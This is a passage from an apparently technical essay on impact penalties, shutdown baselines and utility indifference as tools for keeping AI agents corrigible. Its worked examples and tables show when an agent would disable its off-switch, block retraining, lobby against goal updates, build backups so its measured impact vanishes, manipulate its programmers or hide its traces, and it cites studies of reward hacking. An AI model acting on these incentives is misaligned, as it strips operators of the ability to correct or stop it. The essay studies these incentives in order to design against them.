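Comparing against an absent agent makes more sense when the penalty measures the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities, because the world still has weather, elections and share prices when the agent is off.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, based their penalty on a comparison of this kind. Their AI maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is its utility from the task, *R* is the penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a real probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. *X* is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* is the event that it doesn't.

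One version of *R* describes the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

$$R \;=\; \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

The impact penalty is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any list of values for the chosen variables. The designers hope that an AI could not take over the world without changing some of these variables. They leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its electricity use, and put the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on.

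Another version looks much like AUP. It takes a large set of utility functions and checks that turning on the AI makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. But AUP uses the value the agent could attain by pursuing a goal, while Armstrong and Levinstein use the value the world is expected to have, whoever brings it about. If one of the functions values clean floors, a clean floor has its full value even in a world without the AI, so the baseline values are no longer all zero.

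Armstrong and Levinstein do not discuss switching the AI off once it is running. Their baseline is an AI that never ran, and an AI that stops after a month has already had a month of effects. Still, the running example can show how a penalty on the state of the world would affect the switch. Suppose, for simplicity, that disturbances add up. A running agent disturbs the world by *d*. A press disturbs it by *e*, perhaps because the operators investigate and write reports. Disabling the switch adds *f*, perhaps because somebody finds a cut wire. With a weight of 2, the scores are

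$$\text{score(wait)} = (1-p) - 2\big[(1-p)\,d + p\,e\big], \qquad \text{score(disable)} = 1 - 2(d + f)$$

When all three disturbances are 0.1, disabling the switch scores 0.6 whatever the chance of a press, *p*. Waiting scores 0.75 at *p* = 0.05 and −0.15 at *p* = 0.95, so the agent waits in the first case and disables the switch in the second. It leaves the switch alone only while *p* is below 0.2, so the switch fails as a safety device when the operator is most likely to press it.

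Under AUP, escaping shutdown counts as a large impact because the agent keeps abilities it would have lost. When shutdown is the null action, staying on counts only to the extent that it disturbs the world, and a low-impact agent is meant to keep that disturbance small. With these numbers, a weight of 10 would stop the agent from disabling the switch at any *p* below 1, but the penalty for running would then cancel the whole value of the task. Armstrong and Levinstein limit *u* so that the AI can get close to the maximum fairly easily. This helps because an AI that has nearly finished has little to gain by staying on.

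They also doubt that designers can find the right weight by trial and error. Someone who starts with a very large μ and lowers it step by step might go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that is dangerous. With lasting shutdown as AUP's null action, the running example has no safe range.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer a way to exempt one chosen effect, the AI's message to its users. They compare worlds in which the AI sent the message with worlds in which the AI was off and a random generator happened to produce the same message, so the message adds nothing to the penalty. Designers could exempt operator shutdown in a similar way, but they would need a dummy system with a switch that operators sometimes press even if the AI never ran. Comparing only worlds with a press would then remove the disturbance *e*. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that their exempt message could itself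 be dangerous, and the same would apply to anything the agent achieved through the press.

### Agents that back each other up

The baseline world, in which the AI is off, may still contain another AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal fails, people will probably try again. If the second attempt works, the baseline world will contain much the same AI. The first AI could then do great damage with almost no penalty, if its replacement would have done the same damage.

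If impact is measured against shutdown, two running agents can change the world while neither registers any impact. Suppose they share a job that changes the world by 10 units, and each would finish it alone if the other shut down. The world would still change by 10 units if either agent shut down, so each has a measured impact of zero. An agent could set this up itself by building a backup. The backup doesn't affect the current job, which would get done anyway, and on later jobs each agent's measured impact is zero because the other would do the work without it.

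Armstrong and Levinstein raise the wider risk that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. *Utility vs Probability* describes the underlying method, which makes an AI act as though an event were more or less likely without giving it false beliefs. For example, doubling the utility of every outcome in which the event happens affects the AI's choices in the same way as doubling the odds of the event. If outcomes in which the other agent is running are given zero weight, each agent chooses as though it were alone and counts the full 10 units as its own impact.

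Armstrong and Levinstein also use this indifference. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each considers only the case in which the other is off. In that case the laser would miss, so providing one coordinate has little impact. Since both are on, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it.

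Neither AI's penalty covers the world they are in, where both are running. *high impact from low impact continued* describes the loophole. Alice could build a robot that outputs the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on, and her penalty would cover only the first, harmless case. Armstrong and Levinstein add that if the AIs are robots that can meet, each will see that its assumption is false, and their behaviour becomes undefined. They call the indifference a patch for one problem and don't offer it as evidence that there are no others.

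### Pressure to match the world without the agent

A fixed baseline also gives the agent a reason to hold the world to the course it would have taken under the null action. If an AI cures cancer, the death rate falls below what it would have been without the AI. The AI could reduce the penalty by causing other deaths until the death rate matches the baseline, or by making sure that nobody notices the cure. It could also manipulate its programmers into doing whatever they would have done if it had been off. This stasis incentive is broader than the offsetting described earlier, because the agent may control things that it never changed.

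Shutdown baselines are especially prone to this problem when they compare the world with one in which the AI never ran. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss the fact that the AI had done something, which could affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. In that case the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact, and no penalty weight is safe. Another of their measures treats an AI as low-impact if an observer would need a lot of evidence from the future to tell whether it had ever run. An agent could do well on that measure by leaving few traces or by hiding them.

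Comparing probabilities instead of single futures removes some of the pressure on an AI to correct for its effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter backs a different candidate partly because they ate apricots instead of biscuits. The effect is large but unforeseeable. The AI's estimate of who will win is about the same with either breakfast, so it has nothing to correct. Foreseeable effects, including most of the useful ones, still count.

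The stepwise baseline goes further by taking the past as given, but then the agent has no reason to close a door it has opened. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan for a fixed number of steps, and the penalty compares that plan with doing nothing over the same period. When the period ends, a new comparison begins from the current state of the world. The agent would close the door after itself but would have no reason to reverse changes that people had relied on for years. It could still undo useful work within a period, and the penalty would miss damage that appeared after the period ended.

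### When the default is a crash

All these comparisons are more convincing if stopping is harmless, but sometimes it isn't. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, notes that switching off an AI might not stop machines it has already built. Even an agent that has built no machines may be partway through a task that is dangerous to interrupt. The standard example is a car on a winding road, where taking the null action at any moment leads to a crash. Naiff and Goel extend this example to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm.

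Making shutdown the null action would give such a crash zero penalty and distort the penalties for outcomes short of a crash. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to keep the car's seats dry, and its attainable utility is 1 if the coffee stays in the cup, 0.2 if the car spills it and 0 if the car crashes. A decrease-only penalty is zero in all three cases. An absolute penalty, before weighting, is 1 for driving carefully and 0.2 for spilling the coffee, so careful driving gets the larger penalty.

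Limiting the null action to one step doesn't avoid this. A car usually stays on the road if nobody steers for a tenth of a second, but the penalty needs rollouts to protect the off-switch, and by the end of a rollout the car has left the road. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar fault in the rollout that follows the agent's action. If that rollout allows no further actions, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action, which would let the agent land. But they keep inaction for the baseline, so the penalty would still compare careful driving with a crash.

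Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the baseline. Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 work on future tasks, say it should represent what happens by default. In their view, bad things that happen by default aren't side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. This is reasonable for sushi that a customer is about to eat, but much less convincing for a car that crashes because the agent driving it has stopped steering.

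One fix is to start the baseline at the beginning of the episode, as Krakovna and colleagues recommend. In that baseline, a car that starts in a garage stays there. This fails if the agent takes over from a human driver on the highway, as Lindner and colleagues point out, and it allows offsetting again. Shutdown on a bend also counts as a large impact, because a wrecked car is very different from a parked one. The agent then has a reason to stop the operators from switching it off until the road is straight. Many operators would welcome a few seconds' delay, but an agent that may delay its own shutdown needs to judge correctly when the delay is justified.

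The other repair is to write a safe default for the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, but add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy, which takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there. Pulling over and stopping also requires skill, because the agent has to find somewhere to stop, and a stationary car can block an ambulance.

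A safe default also has to leave the off-switch working. Suppose the designers define "following the road" as a journey that continues whatever the operators do. The agent is then always on in the baseline, so in the running example it disables the switch, just as it did with the starting-state baseline. The default needs to include the operators pressing the switch and how the car responds, such as by slowing down and pulling over before it switches off.

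## What changes if shutdown states are left out of the penalty?

Another way to exempt shutdown is to keep waiting as the baseline and drop some of the comparisons that involve an agent that is off. Whether the off-switch stays protected depends on which comparisons the designers drop. There are three main versions:

- **Full exclusion** drops every comparison in which the agent is off, whether its own action turned it off or it would have been off in the baseline.
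- **Entry exclusion** drops only the charge for going off when waiting would have left the agent on.
- **Operator-only exclusion** drops that same charge, but only if the operators caused the shutdown.

### The three rules in the running example

With a stepwise baseline, the whole penalty for disabling the switch comes from the case in which the operators press it. An agent that waited would then be off, while one that disabled the switch is still on. If nobody presses, both are on and there is nothing to penalize. These are the scores at *p* = 0.95 with the absolute penalty:

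| Rule | Wait | Disable the switch | Self-shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 0.05 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Wait |
| Full exclusion | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | Disable |
| Entry exclusion | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 | Wait |
| Operator-only exclusion | 0.05 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Wait |

Leaving all shutdown states out of the penalty removes the only comparison that discouraged the agent from disabling the switch, because the baseline agent in that comparison is off. Only the task reward is left, and the agent earns more of it by disabling the switch. The same would probably happen in the Correction gridworld, where the AUP agent left the switch alone because its simulation of waiting ended in shutdown.

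Designers could adopt full exclusion by accident. The published AUP formula divides by 0 if shutdown is certain, and a programmer who avoids the error by setting the penalty to 0 exempts the agent exactly when the operators are sure to shut it down. Turner's 2018 version instead gave every action except the null action a prohibitive penalty in this case.

Entry exclusion is safe for the switch but changes little. Operator shutdown already carried no penalty under a stepwise baseline, so entry exclusion removes only the 0.1 penalty on self-shutdown. Operator-only exclusion changes none of the scores.

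The two narrower rules matter more when the agent has a fault. Suppose *p* is only 0.05, and staying on is now worth −1 for the task because the agent is damaging what it works on. The agent can report the fault, which raises the chance of a press to 0.95.

| Rule | Wait | Report the fault | Self-shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | −0.95 | −1.85 | −1.9 | Wait |
| Entry exclusion | −0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | Self-shutdown |
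| Operator-only exclusion | −0.95 | −0.05 | −1.9 | Report |

Disabling the switch scores −1.1 under all three rules. Without an exclusion, the agent keeps doing damage because it would lose too many abilities by stopping. Entry exclusion lets it stop, and operator-only exclusion lets it tell the operators and leave the decision to them. The second is closer to what most operators would want, although it would also exempt a press the agent had deliberately provoked. Both results assume the task reward reflects the damage. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to stop under any of these rules.

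With a starting-state baseline, all three exclusion rules weaken the agent's incentive to disable the switch, but none removes it. Without an exemption, waiting scored −1.85 and disabling the switch scored 1. All three rules raise the score for waiting to 0.05 because they stop penalizing operator shutdown, but disabling still scores 1. The penalty no longer gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, but the task still does. No exclusion rule could do more here, because this baseline never penalized disabling the switch.

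### The agent that never finishes

The strongest argument for leaving out some off states is that penalizing them can deter an agent from finishing its task. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, finishing the task incurred the full penalty λ, just as shutdown did. At λ = 1.5, the agent's net reward for finishing is −0.5, so it does better by standing still. Choosing better auxiliary goals wouldn't help, because dividing the penalty by the scale gives the same result for any set of goals.

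Entry exclusion fixes this because the agent gets the full reward of 1 for finishing, whatever the penalty weight λ. But it can also undo some apparent obedience. In the Correction test, model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Its one-step penalty for disabling the switch is probably tiny even at such weights, so the agent seems to have done this because finishing was no longer worth anything. If the end of the task were exempt, the agent would again have a reason to finish, and therefore to disable the switch.

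In a gridworld, designers can exempt the end of a task without exempting shutdown by using two labels, "finished" and "shut down", and applying entry exclusion only to the first. The penalty still misses damage done on the last step. All the auxiliary values are zero once the agent has finished, so the penalty is the same whether or not the final move breaks a vase. It is λ without the exemption and 0 with it.

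Krakovna and colleagues avoid this gap in their 2020 work on future tasks by having the agent imagine starting another task from the same state of the world when its current one ends. Finishing therefore doesn't count as losing future abilities, but breaking the vase counts against the agent, because a later task might be to put flowers in it. The researchers set the weight on the future-task reward to the highest value that still let the agent complete its current task. In their vase and box gridworlds, agents that used the exact value of this reward finished without side effects.

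The handover must apply only to task completion. If designers also treated operator shutdown as a handover, a shut-down agent would keep a value of 1 on every auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch would then change nothing that the penalty measures, and the scores would be the same as under full exclusion, with 1 for disabling and 0.05 for waiting.

Designers could use a distinction that standard software already makes for this. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, separates termination from truncation. Termination means the agent has reached a final state, after which it receives no more reward. Truncation means that time ran out, and the learning algorithm then uses an estimate of the reward the agent could still have received. For example, if a racing car's last lap ends in termination, it doesn't matter whether the car is about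 to crash as it crosses the line, but if the lap ends in truncation, the car should drive as though the race will continue. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that the choice affects what agents learn. In a small gridworld, an agent that treated the time limit as a real ending failed to learn the best policy for unlimited time.

For the auxiliary goals, then, a designer could code a finished task as a truncation and operator shutdown as a termination. These codes are easy to swap by mistake, because shutdown comes from outside the agent, like a time limit, while the agent finishes the task itself. The distinction is also harder to draw when both endings happen at once, as when a robot vacuum cleaner completes its job by docking and powering down.

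There is another way to deal with the frozen agent, which is to stop fixing the weight in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. A group of overseers, such as smaller models, scores each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action, such as deferring. They drop AUP's scale and adjust the weight after each step:

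$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at step *t* (between 0 and 1), $\alpha$ is the rate of loss the designers will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, a complete failure raises the weight by 0.095 and each step without loss lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 steps without loss to cancel one complete failure.

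Overman and Bayati prove that above some weight their agent always takes the baseline action. Turner and colleagues observed the same paralysis, but here it is useful because the guarantee on the long-run rate of losses depends on the agent having a safe fallback. The paralysis also wears off as safe steps accumulate. The overseers can give a finished task any score, so the method doesn't automatically treat finishing as a loss of all ability, but it also doesn't require them to give shutdown a low score.

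### How the coding of shutdown changes the result

So far, an agent that is off has been worth 0 on every auxiliary goal. Let *v* be that value instead, while an agent that is on is still worth 1. Disabling the switch then adds *p* to the expected task value and 2*p*(1 − *v*) to the penalty. The agent waits only if

$$2(1 - v) > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad v < 0.5$$

The chance of a press cancels out, so the result depends entirely on how the designers value the off state. At *p* = 0.95, waiting scores 0.05 in every row below:

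| How the auxiliary goals treat shutdown | *v* | Disable the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 0 | −0.9 | Wait |
| Absorbing state with reward 0 | 0 | −0.9 | Wait |
| Stuck in place, still earning half | 0.5 | 0.05 | Tie |
| Truncation or handover | 1 | 1 | Disable |

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, having the interaction stop is equivalent to entering an absorbing state (one the agent can never leave) where the reward is always 0. This is true even if the programmer never specifies that reward.

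The effect of that hidden zero depends on the agent's other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. It avoids actions that lead to certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks death if they are all negative, because zero is then the higher reward. Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it can, because the agent stops receiving the constant when it dies.

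AUP has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues prove that adding a constant to an auxiliary reward leaves the unscaled penalty unchanged, since the constant appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The constant cancels only if the agent still receives it after shutdown. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 from each auxiliary goal in the running example while the agent is on, and leaves the off state at 0. Both states are then worth 0, so the penalty for disabling the switch disappears and the agent disables it. Turner and colleagues drew auxiliary rewards from between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem.

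This has also caused trouble in practice. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that are rewarded for resembling an expert. If the rewards are always positive, an agent can earn more by going in circles than by finishing. In their smallest example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps, and an agent that doubles back once earns more than the expert unless the reward for the first step is below about 2 per cent of the reward for the last. The actual ratio would be about 63 per cent. If the rewards are always negative, agents tend to end the episode early. They fixed this by learning a reward for the absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends, instead of implicitly setting it to zero.

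An explicit value would also be useful in an impact penalty, if only because designers could check it. If two of the three auxiliary goals resemble "the floor is clean" and keep their full value while the robot is off, the average *v* is 2/3 and the agent disables its switch. Other goals can help, such as one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that rewards states from which shutdown is still possible. Disabling the switch lowers the agent's score on that goal, so even a penalty that counts only decreases would apply.

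The "stuck" coding comes from the Safe Interruptibility gridworld in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent's shortest path to a goal worth 50 points crosses a tile that interrupts it half the time. An interrupted agent stays on that tile, losing 1 point per step, until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can instead take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. Being stuck gives it a much stronger reason to press the button than an early end to the episode would. An agent interrupted on its fifth step finishes with −100 if it is stuck and −5 if the episode stops there.

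The 0.5 in the table is a rough estimate for random auxiliary goals. If each square has a random reward between 0 and 1, a stuck agent collects about 0.5 per step on average, while a free agent can go to the best square and collect nearly 1. With this estimate, AUP's protection is only just strong enough at a weight of 2.

In the Safe Interruptibility gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues did not find the usual split between decrease-only and absolute penalties. They point to the way interruption is coded, which leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, but there is another possible reason. In their other off-switch gridworld, doing nothing leads to shutdown. Here, an agent that does nothing never reaches the interruption tile, so the inaction baseline contains no shutdown, and an absolute penalty has no large gain to penalize when the agent presses the button. This would be true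 even if interruption ended the episode. This explanation also fits the results for relative reachability, which should treat a stuck agent much like one that is off, since neither can reach many states.

An exclusion rule also requires something to recognize the off state, which is harder when the agent has to interpret its surroundings. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these gridworlds to language models without explaining the rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did very well on the hidden safety score for Safe Interruptibility, averaging about 41, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it had picked the item up. An exclusion that relied on this model's understanding of shutdown would have missed the interruption.

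### Pausing, restarting and retraining

Operators often want something milder than permanent shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes interventions ranging from slowing or pausing an agent, to isolating it, to terminating it completely. An exclusion rule has to specify which of these interventions are left out of the penalty.

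The line between a pause and shutdown can be arbitrary. With the discount factor Turner and colleagues used (γ = 0.996), a 10-step pause leaves about 96 per cent of the agent's attainable utility and a 1,000-step pause leaves about 2 per cent, so the longer pause is almost the same as shutdown.

Suppose the operators will impose the 10-step pause with probability 0.95, and the pause also delays the task. Without an exclusion, waiting scores 0.96 and disabling the switch scores 0.93, so the agent accepts the pause. If full exclusion counts a paused agent as off, disabling the switch scores 1, so the agent disables it to avoid even this short pause. If the rule covers shutdown but not pauses, the agent accepts a pause of 1,000 steps but disables its switch to avoid a shutdown that would lower its score only slightly more. The boundary between pauses and shutdown matters less under entry exclusion,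 where it affects only which stops the agent can cause without a penalty.

Restarting is a problem even when the penalty includes shutdown states. If operators usually switch the agent off to restart it on a different job, the current task is lost, but the restarted machine could still achieve the auxiliary goals. If the chance of a restart is 0.8 and the delay is short, *v* is about 0.8, and disabling the switch scores 0.62, compared with 0.05 for waiting. The more often operators reuse the machine, the less an AUP penalty protects the switch. Designers could prevent this by counting only what the agent can achieve before its next shutdown, which would return *v* to 0.

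The penalty may not apply to retraining in the first place, so exempting retraining may change nothing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats goal updates, like shutdown, as something an agent should accept. An agent that expects an update has a reason to resist it, because afterwards it will no longer pursue its present task. But its attainable utilities may not change, because a retrained agent can be just as capable as before. In the running example, this makes *v* equal to 1, so the agent blocks the update without any penalty. Preventing this would require an additional penalty for interfering with retraining, which an exclusion rule cannot add.

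Even complete termination can be hard to identify when an agent consists of several running programs. Bengio and colleagues leave the retirement of agents to future work, but list steps such as revoking credentials, ending subagents and background tasks, and releasing cloud resources. An agent without credentials may still be running but unable to do anything, which makes it more like the stuck agent than one that is off. Operators could also stop the main program while its subagents keep working. A rule based only on the main program would count this as shutdown and could exempt the effects of everything still running.

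## Does utility indifference repair the penalty?

Exclusion rules change which effects the penalty counts, but the task still gives the agent a reason to stay on. Utility indifference aims to remove that reason. If the operators switch the agent off, its utility function adds a term equal to the utility it expected to get if they left it on, so it loses nothing by being stopped.

### The size of the payment

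*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposes making the AI value being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, without anyone having to understand the rest of its utility function.

Let *X* be an event that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and does nothing if it comes out as 0. For any history leading up to *X*, let $E_1$ be the possible worlds that share this history and continue with *X* = 1, and $E_0$ those that continue with *X* = 0. If *u* is the original utility function and *U* is its expected value within a set of worlds, the new utility of a world $w$ in $E_1$ is

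$$v(w) \;=\; u(w) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

All other worlds keep their old utility. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before *X* then don't depend on how likely the explosion is. The proof treats *X* as a chance event, and Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't change. A quantum measurement also avoids dividing zero by zero, which could happen if the AI became certain that *X* would not come out as 0. An operator's decision to press a switch is less suitable as *X*, because the agent can influence it and sometimes predict it.

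Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a shutdown button. Their agent takes a first action $a_1$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function $U_N$ for the task and a shutdown utility function $U_S$ that rewards stopping properly. If nobody presses, it receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S + f(a_1)$, where

$$f(a_1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

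Both expectations take the first action as given, but the first assumes that nobody presses the button and the second assumes that somebody does. For example, if an agent expects a utility of 8 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down properly, it gets an extra 5 when the button is pressed, so it expects 8 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when told to and, until then, behaves exactly like a task-driven agent that believes nobody will press the button.

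The payment has to change as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may start out indifferent, then win the lottery and have a great deal to lose. Suppose designers fixed the payment at 1 in the running example, and the task later became worth 4. At *p* = 0.95, waiting would score 1.15, while disabling the switch would score 2.1 even after the impact penalty. Updating the payment would raise the score for waiting to 4.

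The minus sign in the formula has also drawn criticism. *utility indifference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, reports that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein objected to a version that subtracts the best attainable shutdown utility. They argued that any negated utility function is suspicious because it may reward the agent for making that utility worse. In Soares and colleagues' version, the subtracted term cancels the shutdown utility on average, so the agent gains nothing by lowering it, but it also loses nothing, which causes a problem later.

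### Task reward or auxiliary goals

Designers could add the payment to the task reward, to the auxiliary goals or to both. In the running example, shutdown has no utility of its own, so the payment for a press is 1 if the agent has waited. Self-shutdown earns no payment, since there is no task left to be compensated for. These are the scores at *p* = 0.95, with the stepwise absolute penalty except in the first row:

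| Design | Wait | Disable the switch | Self-shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on the task, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | Tie |
| Penalty, no payment | 0.05 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Wait |
| Penalty, payment on the task only | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Wait |
| Penalty, payment on the auxiliary goals only | 0.05 | 1 | −2 | Disable |
| Penalty, payment on both | 1 | 1 | −2 | Tie |

Compensating the agent for shutdown on its task alone works best. Indifference removes its motive to resist shutdown, and the penalty adds a motive to leave the switch alone, which indifference does not provide. Compensating the agent on the auxiliary goals as well cancels that added motive, because an agent that waits then expects full value on every auxiliary goal whether or not the operators press the switch, so disabling the switch no longer registers as a gain.

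The combination is also much less fragile than the penalty by itself. The penalty alone failed when the task was worth 3, but with the compensating reward on the task, waiting scores 3 and disabling the switch still scores 1.1. The value of the task no longer matters, because the agent receives it whether it waits or disables the switch. The compensating reward also helps when the operators usually restart the machine, since waiting now scores 1 while disabling the switch still scores 0.62. Any positive penalty weight is enough to make waiting score higher here, as long as an agent that is off has a lower value on the auxiliary goals than one that is on.

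The penalty may do nothing to stop an agent from blocking its own retraining, so indifference may have to prevent this on its own. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the compensating reward from shutdown to any change of goal. When the operators load a new reward function, the agent receives the value it expected under the old one minus the value it expects under the new one. In a simulated car factory, an agent without this term spent resources on lobbying to delay an update, while an agent with it never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. In the running example, adding the term changes the agent's clear preference for blocking the update into indifference.

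The compensatory reward can't fix a badly chosen penalty. Waiting and disabling the switch both score 1 under a decrease-only penalty. With a starting-state baseline, waiting scores −0.9 and disabling the switch scores 1.

### When disabling the switch brings a small gain

A tie is a weak form of safety because it is easily broken, as *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to maximize a person's reward while learning what that reward is. In Carey's games, the AI has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases it heads for an outcome in which the person loses 50 units of reward. The person can order a shutdown only in certain states.

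Carey first sets the compensation equal to the utility the AI would expect once it had reached such a state. If avoiding the state is slightly worse for the AI, it enters the state and obeys the order, and the person can expect to gain 0.9 overall. If avoiding the state is slightly better, perhaps because the AI can reuse the shutdown button's hardware, the AI avoids it, and no instructions from the person can make the expected result positive. The compensation fails because it covers only what happens after the AI reaches the state, not the benefit the AI gets from avoiding it.

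Designers could give the AI a compensating reward equal to what it would get by avoiding shutdown. Carey objects that if the AI is exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. Breaking every tie in the person's favour would make the AI defer whenever it could shut down, which would leave little reason to give it autonomy.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same tipping point by simulating an earlier version of the car factory. The agent could press or disable its own stop button, and either action changed that step's output of cars. The agent did neither at 99 per cent of normal output, was indifferent at 100 per cent, and did one or the other at 101 per cent. Holtman's answer is to make interference harder. For example, the agent's hardware could require regular signed messages from an operations centre, and the operators would "press" the button by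 no longer sending them. To defeat this, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

The impact penalty helps in all of these cases if the agent looks far enough ahead to foresee the press. If disabling the switch brings an extra gain *g*, disabling scores 1 + *g* − 2*p* and waiting scores 1, so the agent waits whenever *g* is less than 2*p*. At *p* = 0.95, it would turn down any gain below 1.9. The penalty also breaks Carey's tie in the right direction without making the agent defer about everything else, because waiting lets the agent get on with the task.

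At *p* = 0.001, though, a gain of 0.01 is enough for the agent to take the switch apart for its wire. It does this when nobody has any reason to stop it, so the switch is missing when the operators need it. The recalculated baseline protected the switch from an agent that saw a person approaching, but it can't help once the switch is gone.

Designers could compute the auxiliary values as though a press always had a probability of at least 0.5. Disabling the switch would then always incur a penalty of at least 1. But when a press is unlikely, damage to the agent's other abilities would count for only about half as much, since the calculation assumes the agent will probably lose those abilities anyway. Computing the values as though a press were certain would leave ordinary side effects unpenalized, much as making shutdown the null action did for the decrease-only penalty.

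### Repairs and successors

Indifference gives an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent prefers any action that is even slightly better for the task, however badly that action turns out if somebody presses the button. An agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, would not spend even a moment of extra computation on making the machines halt at a shutdown command. If the machines can't halt, the expected shutdown utility falls, but the compensation rises by the same amount, so the agent's total expected utility doesn't change.

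An impact penalty makes the repair problem worse. Suppose the switch in the running example is about to fail, and repairing it would use up 0.01 of the task's value. If the agent waits, the switch fails and the agent is sure to stay on. A repair restores the 0.95 chance of being switched off, which lowers every auxiliary goal from 1 to 0.05. With the payment on the task, the scores are:

| Design | Wait | Repair the switch |
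|---|---|---|
| Payment, no penalty | 1 | 0.99 |
| Payment and penalty | 1 | −0.91 |
| Payment and penalty, with operator-only exclusion | 1 | 0.99 |

The penalty treats a working shutdown switch as a loss of ability, so restoring the switch counts against the agent. Exempting only operator shutdown fixes this, but the agent then goes back to mildly neglecting the switch.

Holtman adds a second term to deal with neglect. At each step before the button is pressed, the agent estimates how well it could pursue its shutdown goal if it had to switch to it now. If that estimate falls below a threshold, the agent loses 10,000 points. In one simulation, a physical process was going to disable the assembly line's ability to build electric cars, which the agent would need only after the press. The agent could prevent this by giving up one petrol car. It did nothing when it had only the indifference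 term, but gave up the car when the second term was added.

This term resembles an impact penalty with one carefully chosen auxiliary goal, but it penalizes the agent for falling below a fixed floor instead of comparing it with a baseline. It is the closest thing to a joint test of utility indifference and impact penalties. No published experiment seems to have combined utility indifference with AUP, relative reachability or any other general impact penalty, so the combined scores here come only from arithmetic. In the running example, the agent would repair its switch only if the floor penalty exceeded 1.91, or 0.01 with the operator-only exclusion.

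Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, changes the calculation behind the compensating reward. The agent plans both for a world in which somebody gives the shutdown order and for one in which nobody does, and it ignores its own power to make either more likely. Carey and Everitt (2023) show in *Human Control* that this agent has a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building successors that can't be stopped, but still has no reason to keep its operators properly informed. In the running example, its reward for obeying would also have to overcome the same gap of 1.91 that the penalty creates.

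Ordinary utility indifference needs more favourable conditions. Carey and Everitt prove that it produces an agent that obeys its operators under four assumptions:

- Pursuing the task as though no order will come leaves the operators alert enough to order a shutdown whenever they should.
- It also leaves the agent, and any successors, able to obey.
- Both an order and its absence remain possible whatever the agent does.
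- Shutting down never does net harm.

They say AUP might help with the last of these, since an agent whose effects are small or reversible should be safer to stop. They separately suggest using indifference methods to remove the incentive to lie to operators, but they test neither approach.

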